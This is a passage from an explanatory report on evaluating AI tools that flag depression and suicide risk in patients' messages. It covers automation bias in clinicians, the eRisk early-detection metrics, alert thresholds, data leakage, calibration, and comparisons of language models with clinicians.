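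Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) avoided this flaw in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They asked 220 clinicians, 195 of them in psychiatry, to choose antidepressants for patients in short written cases. Each clinician made five choices alone and 12 with a simulated recommendation. A third of the recommendations were wrong, and some came with an explanation, such as the four facts in the patient's history that had contributed most. Five experts had scored each drug as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1).

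In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital clinicians judged the causes of acute respiratory failure. They saw predictions from a standard model and from deliberately biased models. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

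| | No advice | Right or standard advice | The same, explained | Wrong or biased advice | The same, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues, mean score from 0 to 1 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, accuracy | 73% | 76% | 77% | 62% | 64% |

*(For Jacobs and colleagues, "explained" means the version that listed facts from the patient's history.)*

In both experiments, bad advice harmed clinicians' decisions more than good advice improved them. Correct recommendations didn't significantly improve the antidepressant choices, and clinicians scored 0.36 overall with or without advice, while the simulated system alone would have scored 0.67. Explanations did not protect clinicians from bad advice in either study. In the antidepressant study, clinicians scored lowest after wrong advice with an explanation, but the differences between explanation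 types were too small to show that the explanation lowered the score. Clinicians' confidence hardly changed, so it gave them no sign that they were doing badly.

The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points lost with the biased models, a difference that chance could explain. They should have helped more, since they sometimes highlighted plainly irrelevant features such as low bone density. Text explanations might do better, because a quotation from a message is easier to interpret than an X-ray heatmap. The antidepressant study gives some reason to doubt this, since its facts were also in plain words.

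Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. When later ones were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

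Withholding doubtful output can also lead to errors. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), hiding inaccurate predictions restored part of the accuracy that clinicians had lost by seeing them, but clinicians then more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. A psychologist might likewise take "no estimate" to mean that nothing is wrong.

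Mental health research has produced little evidence of this kind since the antidepressant study. *Effect of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Trust of Mental Health Professionals* (De Oliveira, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) tested Boamente, a system that looks for suicidal thoughts in Brazilian Portuguese text typed on smartphones. Professionals were more critical of its predictions when they saw explanations, and trusted it too much when they did not. This is encouraging, but a change in trust does not show that professionals made better decisions, since more critical readers may also reject correct alerts. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) reports that an extra confirmation step raised acceptance of AI diagnoses by 23%, but its psychologists were simulated and followed probabilities that the researchers had programmed.

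### Interpretable models or better validation?

These results bear on a disagreement about whether to explain complex models at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputes that simpler models are necessarily less accurate, especially for structured data with meaningful features, because developers can correct the mistakes they can see.

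Rudin's argument is harder to defend for free text, because the features are words whose meaning depends on context. Linear models performed much worse than the neural networks in Islam and colleagues' comparison. A defender of Rudin could answer that accuracy means little when the labels are poor, and that seeing one of Ernala and colleagues' models rely on words such as "stigma" helped to show why it failed on patients.

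A more serious problem is that people may miss a model's errors even when they can see how it works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

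Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam take a different position in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They accept that explanations can help developers examine a model's general behaviour, but doubt that current methods can justify a single decision to a clinician or patient. A heatmap shows which parts of the input influenced a prediction, but clinicians must infer why, and they often assume a good reason. They think thorough validation protects patients better. Doctors already use treatments whose mechanisms are uncertain but whose benefits have been established in trials.

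Validation gives only an average, so if a tool's alerts are right 80% of the time, the psychologist still has to work out whether today's is among the other 20%. Validation data can also share the training data's flaws, as Ernala and colleagues' did until they used data from patients. Unlike a heatmap, a quotation lets the psychologist check a claim about the patient against the patient's own words, regardless of how the model produced the claim.

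The experiments support Ghassemi and colleagues on the most important decision, whether to use the tool at all. A clinic should not accept a weakly validated tool because of its explanations. Rudin's advice is more useful for choosing between tools that validate about equally well. In that case, the clinic should take the one its staff can inspect. It is still unclear whether quotations help psychologists catch errors, but a clinic can test this directly.

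### A study with 30 psychologists

Small experiments of this kind are practical. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* reports on one with 22 physicians and 16 written cases, half of them with AI lists that omitted the correct diagnosis. The clinic's version could look like this:

| Element | Plan |
|---|---|
| Participants | 30 psychologists with varied experience who treat depression and did not help to build the tool |
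| Cases | 36 archived cases, used with the patients' consent, each with a week of messages, the record up to that week and PHQ-9 scores from before and after it |
| Conditions | (A) messages and record; (B) the same plus the tool's estimate; (C) the same plus the estimate and its explanation |
| Rotation | Three sets of 12 cases and three groups of ten psychologists. Everyone reads each case once, and each case appears in all three conditions across the groups |
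| Wrong outputs | Four in each set: two missed deteriorations and two false alarms |
| Decision | Whether to contact the patient before the next session |
| Correct answer | Contact if the later PHQ-9 score was at least five points higher. Two senior clinicians who have not seen the tool's output confirm each case |
| Main outcome | Share of correct decisions on the 12 cases with wrong outputs |
| Other outcomes | Correct decisions on the other 24 cases, missed deteriorations and needless calls counted separately, time taken, confidence, and whether the psychologist opened the full message |

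The wrong outputs should be real mistakes that the tool made on cases outside its training data, shown with the explanations it gave, because invented mistakes may be easier to spot. If the tool has made too few mistakes, the clinic can invent some and have a physician check that each is wrong and each case believable, as in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. The researchers should tell participants beforehand that the tool makes mistakes, but not how often or where, and tell them afterwards which outputs were wrong.

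The clinic could add six cases of deterioration in which half of the psychologists see "no estimate" and the other half have no tool, to test whether seeing "no estimate" reassures them. It could also test whether psychologists read the reasons by using a method from another study. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the contributions of different features and showed doctors the faulty explanations without warning. If psychologists do equally well with shuffled reasons, the real ones are not informing their decisions.

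The study's overall accuracy needs adjusting because a third of the outputs are wrong by design. Suppose the tool raises accuracy by six percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 15 when it is wrong. The net effect in the study would be a loss of one point. If the tool were wrong in only 10% of real cases, the net effect would be a gain of about four points.

The clinic should write down what counts as failure before the first psychologist takes part. The tool fails if, when its estimate is wrong, psychologists' rate of correct decisions is at least ten percentage points lower with the estimate and explanation than with no tool. The explanation fails if psychologists do no better on those cases with the explanation than with the estimate alone, and it fails badly if they also become more confident.

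Each condition yields 120 decisions on the cases with wrong outputs. If about 70% are correct, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions is roughly 12 percentage points either way, and possibly more because each psychologist makes several of the decisions. The test could therefore detect a drop in accuracy as large as the radiologists', but not an effect as small as the heatmaps'. If the results can't rule out a ten-point loss, the tool hasn't passed, and the clinic would need to test more psychologists or more cases before letting staff use it.

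## Deciding when to alert

Developers have to decide how confident a tool's prediction must be to trigger an alert, and how long the tool may take to reach that confidence. What counts as "real time" depends on the action the alert is meant to prompt. A person in immediate danger who writes to a crisis service needs a reply within minutes. A relapse usually builds over days or weeks, so an alert can still be useful a day after the first sign. For behavioural addictions such as gambling, *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (2026) describes systems that continually update a person's estimated risk and respond to early warning signs, such as more use at night or a shift towards negative language.

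### Where the time goes

The delay between writing and response has four parts. The crisis column below shows an illustrative time budget, and the other column follows the 2 a.m. message from the hypothetical clinic example.

| Part of the delay | Crisis message, ten minutes in all | The man's message, sent on Tuesday at 02:04 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival: the tool receives enough text to judge | Seconds, so one message has to be enough | Seconds |
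| Processing: the model calculates a score and an explanation | Seconds | Up to a minute |
| Queueing: the alert waits for someone to be free | Up to five minutes | Almost seven hours, until 09:00 |
| Human review: a clinician reads the record and responds | Up to four minutes | Up to two hours |

The software accounts for about a minute of the man's nine-hour wait, so he would benefit from a psychologist on duty at night but not from a faster model.

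Software can shorten waits by reordering the queue. In *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health*, Swaminathan, López and colleagues attribute long waits on messaging platforms to services' limited capacity to sort messages by urgency. Their system, Crisis Message Detector 1 (CMD-1), cut patients' waits from ten hours to under ten minutes, according to Stanford HAI, the university's artificial intelligence institute.

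With a user-level model, waiting for messages to arrive can take longer than everything else, because the tool may need several messages to assess a person, and that person may not write again for days.

### Alerting now or waiting

In sequential assessment, the tool updates its estimate with each new piece of text and then either alerts or waits. An early alert rests on little evidence, but waiting for more may leave no time to help. The main public test of this trade-off is eRisk, a yearly competition that also produced the Reddit collections used by Manduru and Domeniconi.

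*Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which a server releases one discussion thread per user in each round, including what other people wrote. Each system then either alerts or waits. An alert is final, but a system that waits can still alert in any later round.

A round is therefore one thread, not a fixed period of time. The 102 depressed users in the 2025 test each took part in about 398 threads over about 1,695 days, or roughly one thread every four days. At that pace, round 8 comes about a month after the first thread and round 50 about seven months after it. The pace varies, since some people join ten threads in one night and then post nothing for weeks. The count also starts with the first thread in the collection, which may come long after the depression began, so an alert in an early round can still be late in the illness.

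### Two ways to score a late alert

Early Risk Detection Error (ERDE) gives each user a cost and averages the costs, so lower is better. In the version called ERDE50, a missed case costs 1 and a correct decision not to alert costs 0. Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, gives the cost of a false alarm as 0.1296. A correct alert in round k costs:

1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − 50))

The organisers also report a latency-weighted F1. It starts from this penalty for each correct alert:

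penalty = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−0.0078 × (k − 1)))

The system's speed is 1 minus the median penalty across its correct alerts, and its latency-weighted F1 is F1 multiplied by speed.

| Outcome | Cost in ERDE50 | Penalty in latency-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alert in round 8 | Practically 0 | 0.03 |
| Correct alert in round 50 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Correct alert in round 60 | 0.99995 | 0.23 |
| Missed case | 1 | None, but F1 falls |
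| False alarm | 0.1296 | None, but F1 falls |

Nearly all of the increase in ERDE50's penalty for late alerts happens between rounds 45 and 55, so an alert in round 40 scores as well as one in round 8, and an alert in round 60 scores as badly as none. Parapar and colleagues list this steep rise among ERDE's flaws and also consider the score hard to interpret. In 2025, one run that flagged almost every user scored 0.10, another that found 1% of the depressed users scored 0.11, and the best runs scored 0.03.

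Latency-weighted F1 penalizes delay more gradually, but it uses the median delay, so it doesn't reflect how late the slowest alerts are. If eight of 15 correct alerts came by round 8, the other seven could come in round 400 without changing the speed score.

A clinic could use the shape of the ERDE curve, measure the delay in hours, and place the steep part at its own deadline, such as the patient's next session.

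### Inside one entry

Chiu's system, Snugi-AI, is simple enough to follow from post to alert:

1. An encoder called MentalRoBERTa, which its developers trained on 13.6 million sentences from mental health discussions on Reddit, turns each of the user's posts into 768 numbers.
2. The system averages these numbers over all posts so far and adds two more, based on how many words and posts the user has written. It never has to process an old post again.
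3. A small neural network converts the result into a probability that the user is depressed.
4. Another small network, the stopping policy, decides whether this is the moment to alert. It uses the current probability, the change since the previous round, the highest value so far, the round number and the word count.
5. The system alerts once the policy's output has stayed at 0.5 or above for three rounds in a row, and never before round 5.

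The three-round rule keeps a single bad day from triggering an alert. One depressed user's score jumped in round 9 but fell back, and the system alerted only after the score had stayed high from round 12 through round 14.

For each depressed user, Chiu marked the first round with a probability above 0.5 as the moment to alert, and trained the policy to reproduce those marks. ERDE50 only determined when training stopped, although Chiu describes the policy as directly optimising it.

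On the 2026 test, which covered 523 users and 500 rounds, four versions using the same encoder performed as follows:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | ERDE50 | Latency-weighted F1 | Median alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.5, three rounds in a row | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.70 | Round 9 |
| Threshold that falls from 0.85 to 0.50 over time | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.69 | Round 14 |
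| Learned policy | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.67 | Round 8 |
| Learned policy, plus other people's posts | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.70 | Round 8 |

The last version, Chiu's main entry, was correct in four out of five alerts but missed about a third of the depressed users. The learned policy did slightly better than the fixed threshold on ERDE50, but no better on latency-weighted F1. Precision rose from 0.71 to 0.80 when the input included other people's posts, which may help the model identify who in a conversation is unwell. That gain is uncertain, because precision on Chiu's validation data was the same with and without those posts.

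The validation data also show that ERDE50 can give a better score to a system that a clinic would not choose. Among 179 users, the fixed threshold eventually found all 20 who were depressed, while the learned policy missed three. Yet the policy had a slightly better ERDE50, at 0.0267 against 0.0274. This is probably because the fixed threshold found a few people well after round 50, when ERDE50 penalises a correct alert as heavily as a miss, although most psychologists would prefer the late alert.

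Waiting longer would not have prevented some false alerts. Nine validation users without a depression label triggered an alert in round 6 or 7 in every version, with probabilities above 0.97, and their scores stayed high. They wrote with empathy about depression, describing other people's experiences or their own past episodes. Chiu tried keeping only the posts that resembled BDI-II symptoms, but this doubled the error measure ERDE50, partly because the empathetic writers then looked even more depressed.

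Three depressed users had the opposite problem: their probability never rose above 0.30 in hundreds of rounds, so the policy had no high score to act on. A stopping policy can only choose when to act on the classifier's probabilities; it can't correct them. Clinics should especially expect the first kind of error, because patients in treatment often write about earlier episodes or about a friend who is struggling.

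### Results across eRisk

In the official 2026 results that Chiu reproduces, the team HUGETIME had the highest F1, 0.83, with a precision of 0.80 and a median alert in round 9. UNED-GELP had an F1 of 0.82 and a median alert in round 4. Both had a latency-weighted F1 of 0.81. The fastest of the listed teams, erisk-cedri, had a median alert in round 2 and an F1 of 0.75.

A system can also alert early by flagging many users who are not depressed. In *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025*, Marmol-Romero, Garcia-Vega and colleagues (2025) report that their five runs found all 102 depressed users, with a median alert in round 2 or 3, but had a precision of only 0.17 to 0.24. Even the most precise run raised more than 300 false alarms among the 807 other users. That year's winning run had a median alert in round 8, found about 96 of the 102 depressed users and raised about 29 false alarms. The two systems differed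 in much more than how long they waited, so waiting explains only part of the gap. Another run by the winning team, with a median alert in round 4, had lower precision than the winning run (0.72 versus 0.77) and slightly higher recall (0.96 versus 0.94).

Computing time made little practical difference. Chiu's system finished the 2026 test in 86 minutes, or about ten seconds per round for all users together. The slower systems took up to six days, but that is only about 17 minutes per round, and users might take days to join another thread.

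A chatbot can ask for evidence instead of waiting for it. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (Gong and Guecha, 2026) describes the competition's conversational task, in which systems interviewed 20 simulated people and estimated their BDI-II scores. The rules forbade direct questions about depression. Longer interviews lost points, and the penalty reached 0.5 at 30 messages.

Gong and Guecha used one language model to ask the questions and another to update all 21 symptom scores after every reply. The interview lasted at most 18 turns. It could end sooner if the scoring model was sufficiently confident about every symptom, if the total score had moved by less than two points over three turns, or if the conversation had covered 70% of the symptoms. The last two rules check different things, because the total can be stable before important topics have been discussed.

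Their best run was off by an average of about 5.9 points on the 63-point scale and used 11.5 messages per interview. The winning team, pjmathematician, was off by about 4.7 points and used six messages. Both placed 11 of the 20 people in the correct severity category. The errors could be serious. Gong and Guecha's two configurations gave scores of 28 and 20 to a simulated person whose true score was 6. Real patients may be harder to interview than simulated ones, but a clinic's chatbot would be free to ask about depression openly.

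### From costs to a threshold

The competition fixes the cost of each error, whereas a clinic has to choose its own. Let p be the probability that a person is a case, C_fp the cost of a false alarm, and C_fn the harm from a missed case that a timely alert would have prevented. An alert is wasted if the person is not a case, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Alerting is the cheaper choice when:

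p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

A service willing to review 20 false alarms to avoid one missed case, the ratio behind CMD-1, should alert when the predicted probability of a case exceeds 1/21, or about 0.048. Most alerts would have probabilities above this minimum, so more than one in 21 alerts would be correct.

ERDE50's penalties imply a threshold of 0.1296 / 1.1296, or about 0.115. The formula also works backwards, from a threshold to the ratio of the penalties. The invented clinic's threshold of 0.30 implies that a missed deterioration is only 2.3 times as bad as a needless call. This might be reasonable, because its staff read every message within one working day, so an alert saves hours rather than a week. If the psychologists think 2.3 is far too low, they should lower the threshold.

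The rule needs calibrated probabilities, because it assumes that a score of 0.048 means a one in 21 chance of a true case. Suppose one message in 50 comes from a true case, but the developer trained the model on equal numbers of cases and non-cases and didn't correct its scores for the difference. A score of 0.048 would then mean a true probability of about 0.001, and staff would review almost a thousand false alarms for each true case at that score. The correct threshold for this model's scores would be 0.71.

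Chiu's classifier has a similar distortion because Chiu counted each depressed user 7.9 times in training to offset their rarity. If the classifier is otherwise well calibrated, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.11. That almost equals the threshold implied by ERDE50's penalties, which may be why the plain fixed threshold was so hard to beat.

So far the choice has been between alerting now and never alerting, but a monitoring tool can also wait for the next message, as the eRisk systems do. Suppose the man's probability of deterioration is 0.33, a false alarm has a loss of 1, and a week of unnoticed deterioration has a loss of 20. If the harm builds evenly, each day of unnoticed deterioration adds a loss of 20/7, or about 2.9. Alerting now has an expected loss of 0.67. Waiting until tomorrow has an expected loss of at least 0.33 × 20/7, or about 0.94, even if tomorrow's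 message shows for certain whether he is deteriorating, so the tool should alert now.

At a probability of 0.10, an alert has an expected loss of 0.90 and a day's wait has one of 0.29, so waiting may be better if the patient is likely to write again and say something informative. With these losses, waiting can be better only below a probability of about 0.26. It also needs a time limit, because a patient who is getting worse may stop writing. Chiu's rule of three confident rounds would suit this clinic badly, because the man has sent only two messages since his last session and might not send a third before the next one.

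### What the staff can handle

The cheapest threshold on paper may produce more alerts than anyone can read. Suppose the clinic receives 400 messages a week, 25 of them from patients who are getting worse, and each alert takes ten minutes. With calibrated probabilities, the results might be:

| Threshold | Alerts | Correct | False | Missed cases | Staff time | Total cost at 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
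| 0.048 | 140 | 22 | 118 | 3 | 23 h 20 min | 178 |
| 0.115 | 60 | 16 | 44 | 9 | 10 h | 224 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 3 h 20 min | 331 |

The lowest threshold, 0.048, has the lowest total cost, as the formula predicts. But if the duty psychologist has two hours a day for alerts, the clinic can review only 60 a week. At 0.048, the backlog would grow by 80 alerts a week, and correct alerts would wait behind false ones. The clinic has to either use 0.115 or find another 13 hours of staff time a week to use 0.048, which would catch six more cases.

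Even 60 alerts a week may be too many, because they don't arrive evenly across working hours. The clinic is closed from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, which is 38% of the week. If messages arrive at a steady rate, about 23 alerts will be waiting on Monday morning. One psychologist would need almost four hours to handle them, but the clinic has promised a response within two. The clinic needs a second psychologist on Mondays, or a threshold high enough to cut alerts to about 30 a week.

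Sorting the queue by probability reduces the harm from too many alerts. Parapar and colleagues also score systems on this ranking, since a professional could work down the list. A system can rank people well even if its alerts are poor. In one run by Marmol-Romero and colleagues, the ten users ranked highest after a single thread were all depressed, although the same run later raised more than 300 false alarms.

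It is safer for a clinic to keep the threshold, review the messages with the highest probabilities first, and record how many alerts miss the two-hour limit. If it instead dropped the threshold and reviewed the top 12 messages each day, then on a quiet day the psychologist would call people who are probably fine, and on a bad day the review might leave out a thirteenth patient with a probability of 0.40. If the number of late alerts keeps rising, the clinic needs more staff time or a narrower use for the tool.

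## Measuring accuracy on new people and new platforms

The clinic's alert threshold works only if the tool's probabilities are right for its own patients. The clinic can check this on stored messages before anyone acts on an alert. But the results will look too good if there is data leakage, which means that the model picked up information about the test messages during development or relies on clues that will be missing in real use.

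| Leak | Example | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| The same person in the training and test data | A patient signs every message "cheers, Dan", and the model learns that Dan is usually unwell | Put everything one person wrote on the same side of the split |
| Later messages in the training data | The model learns from June's messages that patients got worse during a medication shortage, then "predicts" this for other messages from June | Train on earlier dates and test on later ones |
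| Giveaway words | A post names the forum that supplied its label | Remove such words, and choose non-cases who write about the same subjects as the cases |
| Near-duplicates | A patient's email repeats the previous message underneath the new one | Look for close copies before splitting, and keep them together |
| Choices made on the test data | The developer tries 20 thresholds and reports the best result | Choose on a separate validation set, then use the test set once |
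| Posts that a language model has already read | A public post was in the model's training text, next to the forum's name | Use private messages, or posts newer than the model's training data |

### Splitting by person and by date

Splitting messages at random puts most people in both the training set and the test set. Suppose 80% of messages go into the training set. If a test message comes from a patient who wrote only three messages, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set. The model can then do well by recognising the writer.

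The clinic could instead train on 300 patients' messages up to the end of June and test on 100 other patients' messages from July onwards. It would discard the second group's earlier messages. It can use the first group's later messages to test separately how well the tool follows patients whose earlier messages were in the training data. Steps such as choosing a vocabulary or scaling the features must use only the training data.

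In *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues (2026) sorted 60,889 Reddit and Twitter posts into nine categories, including depression, suicidal ideation and "normal". Their best system, which combined a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini with a support vector machine that used word frequencies, was 93.9% accurate. They split the data by post, and the dataset has no author identifiers, so they could not tell how many writers appeared in both the training and test sets. They discuss this leakage openly and describe their accuracy figures as upper bounds.

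Before splitting the data, they had also translated a random tenth of the posts into French and back to create extra examples, so a post could be in the training data while its paraphrase was in the test data. A search for pairs with almost the same words found matches for 166 of the 12,178 test posts. The support vector machine was 96.4% accurate on those posts and 91.8% on the rest, so removing them lowered its overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

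That check probably missed most of the paraphrases, because translation changes the words. If the dataset contains both versions of a tenth of the posts, about 1,500 test posts should have a counterpart in the training data. Comparing embeddings would find more of these pairs, and creating the paraphrases after the split would avoid the problem.

The labels may also have leaked into the text, since most came from the forum where a post appeared. Kallstenius and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial share of the accuracy may reflect each forum's vocabulary and topics. The support vector machine reached an F1 of 99% for personality disorder, while GPT-4o mini without fine-tuning reached 16%. A gap that large suggests that the support vector machine was using word frequencies to tell where the posts came from. Even if forum names were deleted, a post's subject would still be a clue to its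 source.

### Freezing the model and testing it elsewhere

Once development ends, the clinic has to freeze everything that affects the output: the model's weights, the text cleaning, the alert threshold, the prompt and the version of any hosted model. Changing the prompt alone can greatly affect accuracy. Kallstenius and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to write the name of a category, but first tested it with a prompt that asked for a letter code. It was 74.5% accurate with that prompt and 88.6% accurate with the one used in training.

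The frozen model then needs external validation, a test on people, services or platforms whose data were not used to build it. This matters because, of the schizophrenia models that Ernala and colleagues trained on data from Twitter users, the one that did best on its own kind of data did worst on patients. For the invented clinic, a good external test would use messages from a second clinic with different staff and a different messaging service.

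The test should check calibration as well as ranking. Suppose the second clinic supplies 1,000 messages:

| Predicted probability | Messages | Cases expected | Cases observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 800 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 150 | 27 | 30 |
| Above 0.30 | 50 | 25 | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | 76 | 78 |

The totals almost match, but the individual probabilities are too extreme. Messages in the top group had an average prediction of 50%, but only 32% were cases. This pattern is common when a model has fitted its training data too closely. The second clinic can correct the probabilities by fitting two numbers, one that shifts all the log-odds and one that shrinks them, and then checking the corrected model on further messages. If the model also ranks messages badly, this correction won't fix the ranking.

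### What 67 studies add up to

Tang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Wild*, pooled 67 studies of depression and social media published between 2022 and early 2025. Average performance was much lower on the tasks closest to clinical assessment:

| Task | Average correlation with the label |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a post indicates depression | 0.75 |
| Decide whether a person is depressed | 0.53 |
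| Estimate how severe a person's depression is | 0.25 |

A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in severity. Tang and colleagues' headline figure of 0.80 is higher than all three averages, apparently because it includes only the best system from each study.

The order of the three tasks is believable, but the sizes of the gaps are not reliable. When a study did not report a correlation, Tang and colleagues converted its AUC, or its sensitivity and specificity, into one. The standard conversion from AUC first calculates d, the distance between the average scores of cases and non-cases in standard deviations:

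d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

r = d / √(d² + 1 / (p × (1 − p)))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and p is the proportion of cases. An AUC of 0.85 gives a d of 1.47. The correlation is then 0.59 if 50% of people are cases, 0.40 if 10% are, and 0.14 if 1% are, even though the model ranks people equally well in all three situations. Some of the difference between two groups of studies may therefore come from how researchers balanced their datasets. The severity studies may also have reported correlations directly, in which case the table compares converted figures with unconverted ones.

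Missing information is another problem, since only 27.4% of the models in the review were reported in enough detail for a conversion. Few studies published their full tables of counts, so Tang and colleagues also pooled accuracy and F1 separately, using a formula for the sampling error of correlations.

In their review, Tang and colleagues report that models trained on clinical labels or established questionnaires perform significantly worse, but the support for this finding is weak. The printed test result is t = −0.12 with p < 0.001. These values cannot both be right, because a t that close to zero means almost no difference. Even if the finding were correct, it would not be an argument against clinical labels, because the only one of Ernala and colleagues' models that worked well on patients was trained on them.

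The review also reports that in five studies that trained a model on one platform and tested it on another, the correlation fell by an average of 42.5 percentage points. F1 fell by only 4.5%, which is hard to reconcile with the drop in correlation. Two of the three papers cited for these figures were published before the review's starting date, and one of those two is about classifying cells in genomics. A developer should expect some loss on a new platform but has to measure directly how large it is.

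### Models compared with clinicians

*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations from krisenchat, a German crisis service for people up to age 25. Four psychologists from the service read 100 transcripts and marked 16 risk factors, such as hopelessness, a suicide plan or a previous attempt. The weighted total placed each person at low, moderate, high or very high risk, and the researchers chose 25 people from each level. Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model that is now old, marked the same factors 30 times per transcript, and the researchers used the majority answer.

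The results below are for a prompt that included examples, with the model's randomness set to zero:

| Risk level | Agreement among psychologists (alpha) | Model's sensitivity | Model's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.91 | 50% | 92% |
| Moderate | 0.67 | 42% | 67% |
| High | 0.63 | 48% | 70% |
| Very high | 0.76 | 31% | 92% |

The model was close to guessing for people at moderate risk and missed most people at very high risk. The table's scoring is somewhat strict, because it counts a very-high-risk person rated "high" as a miss, although a service might treat both ratings as urgent. The samples were also small, so the true value behind the 31% could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 53%.

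Without examples in the prompt, the model identified only 6% of the very-high-risk group, yet it gave the same rating on all 30 attempts. A supplier's claim that a tool is consistent is therefore not evidence that it is accurate. The model's written reasoning was also unreliable. In one case, the reasoning included the patient's confirmation of a suicide plan but ended with the conclusion that there was no explicit suicidal ideation.

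Some of these errors may come from how little text the model saw. For each question, the software gave it at most five short passages, while the typical person at very high risk had written 370 messages. A newer model that reads the whole conversation might do much better.

*Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* (Holley, Daly and colleagues, 2025) reports far better results with invented text. GPT-4o mini wrote 500 journal entries using prompts from NeuroFlow, a digital health platform. The lead author works for the company that runs it. About half of the entries were meant to express suicidal thoughts. Two clinicians kept the entries that seemed "passably human", and a researcher chose 125 of those. Five other clinicians and five GPT models then rated each entry as no, low, moderate or high risk.

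The models' combined rating matched the clinicians' consensus exactly for 65.6% of entries. When the researchers reduced the four levels to "intervene" or "do not intervene", agreement rose to 92%, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 91%. Agreement was 100% for the entries the clinicians felt most confident about and 83% for those they felt least confident about. The clinicians barely agreed with one another on the least certain entries (kappa 0.12), so their consensus was a weak standard where a second opinion would be most useful.

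The entries had no real authors to interview or follow up. They also expressed the risk specified in the instructions, whereas a real patient may hide suicidal thoughts or mention them only to a friend. Selecting entries that seemed human probably removed odd ones, which are common in real journals. GPT-4o mini was also one of the models tested, so it was assessing text it had generated. Synthetic text is still useful for a cheap first check, because a tool that misses plainly worded invented cases is unlikely to be safe with real ones.

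The mixture of cases was also artificial. Clinicians judged that 40% of the entries needed intervention, and at that rate, 87% of the models' alerts would be correct. If only 2% of real entries needed intervention, about 18% of alerts would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

Both studies used clinicians' majority opinion as the correct answer, so neither could show a model outperforming the clinicians. Showing that would require a standard independent of their opinion. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people and models judged replies to suicidal remarks and were scored against expert suicidologists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than trained mental health professionals, ChatGPT-4o did about as well as counsellors with master's degrees, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did about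 as well as untrained school staff. All three models have since been superseded. A fairer test for the invented clinic's purpose would ask psychologists and the tool to predict which patients' next PHQ-9 scores will rise.

### Whether the score measures depression

A score can predict its label well without measuring what it is meant to measure. In Thomas and colleagues' sample, people at low risk had typically written 74 messages, a fifth as many as those at very high risk. A program that only counted messages would therefore appear to detect suicide risk. Psychologists look for such problems by testing several kinds of validity.

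Content validity means that a measure covers the full range of what it is supposed to measure. Low and colleagues test it with lists of phrases that clinicians consider unmistakable, such as "I'm a burden" for feeling burdensome, and count how many the model recognises. A model for eating problems could miss "anorexia" and still have a high AUC if the word is rare in the test data. One of their methods compared conversations from a crisis line with a single typical phrase for each problem. It had an average AUC of 0.82 but recognised only 51% of the clinicians' phrases. A version that used all the phrases had the same AUC and recognised every one, but it was bound to, because the test reused the phrases it was built on. The clinic should write its list independently of the tool and include the indirect ways its own patients describe each symptom.

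Convergent validity means that a score rises and falls with other measures of the same thing. The clinic's depression score should correlate with the PHQ-9 and with an interviewer's rating of severity. Discriminant validity means the score correlates less with measures of other things. If it correlates at 0.50 with the PHQ-9 and 0.49 with an anxiety questionnaire, it probably measures general distress. Some overlap is normal because depression and anxiety often occur together. The clinic should also check the score against message length and physical illness.

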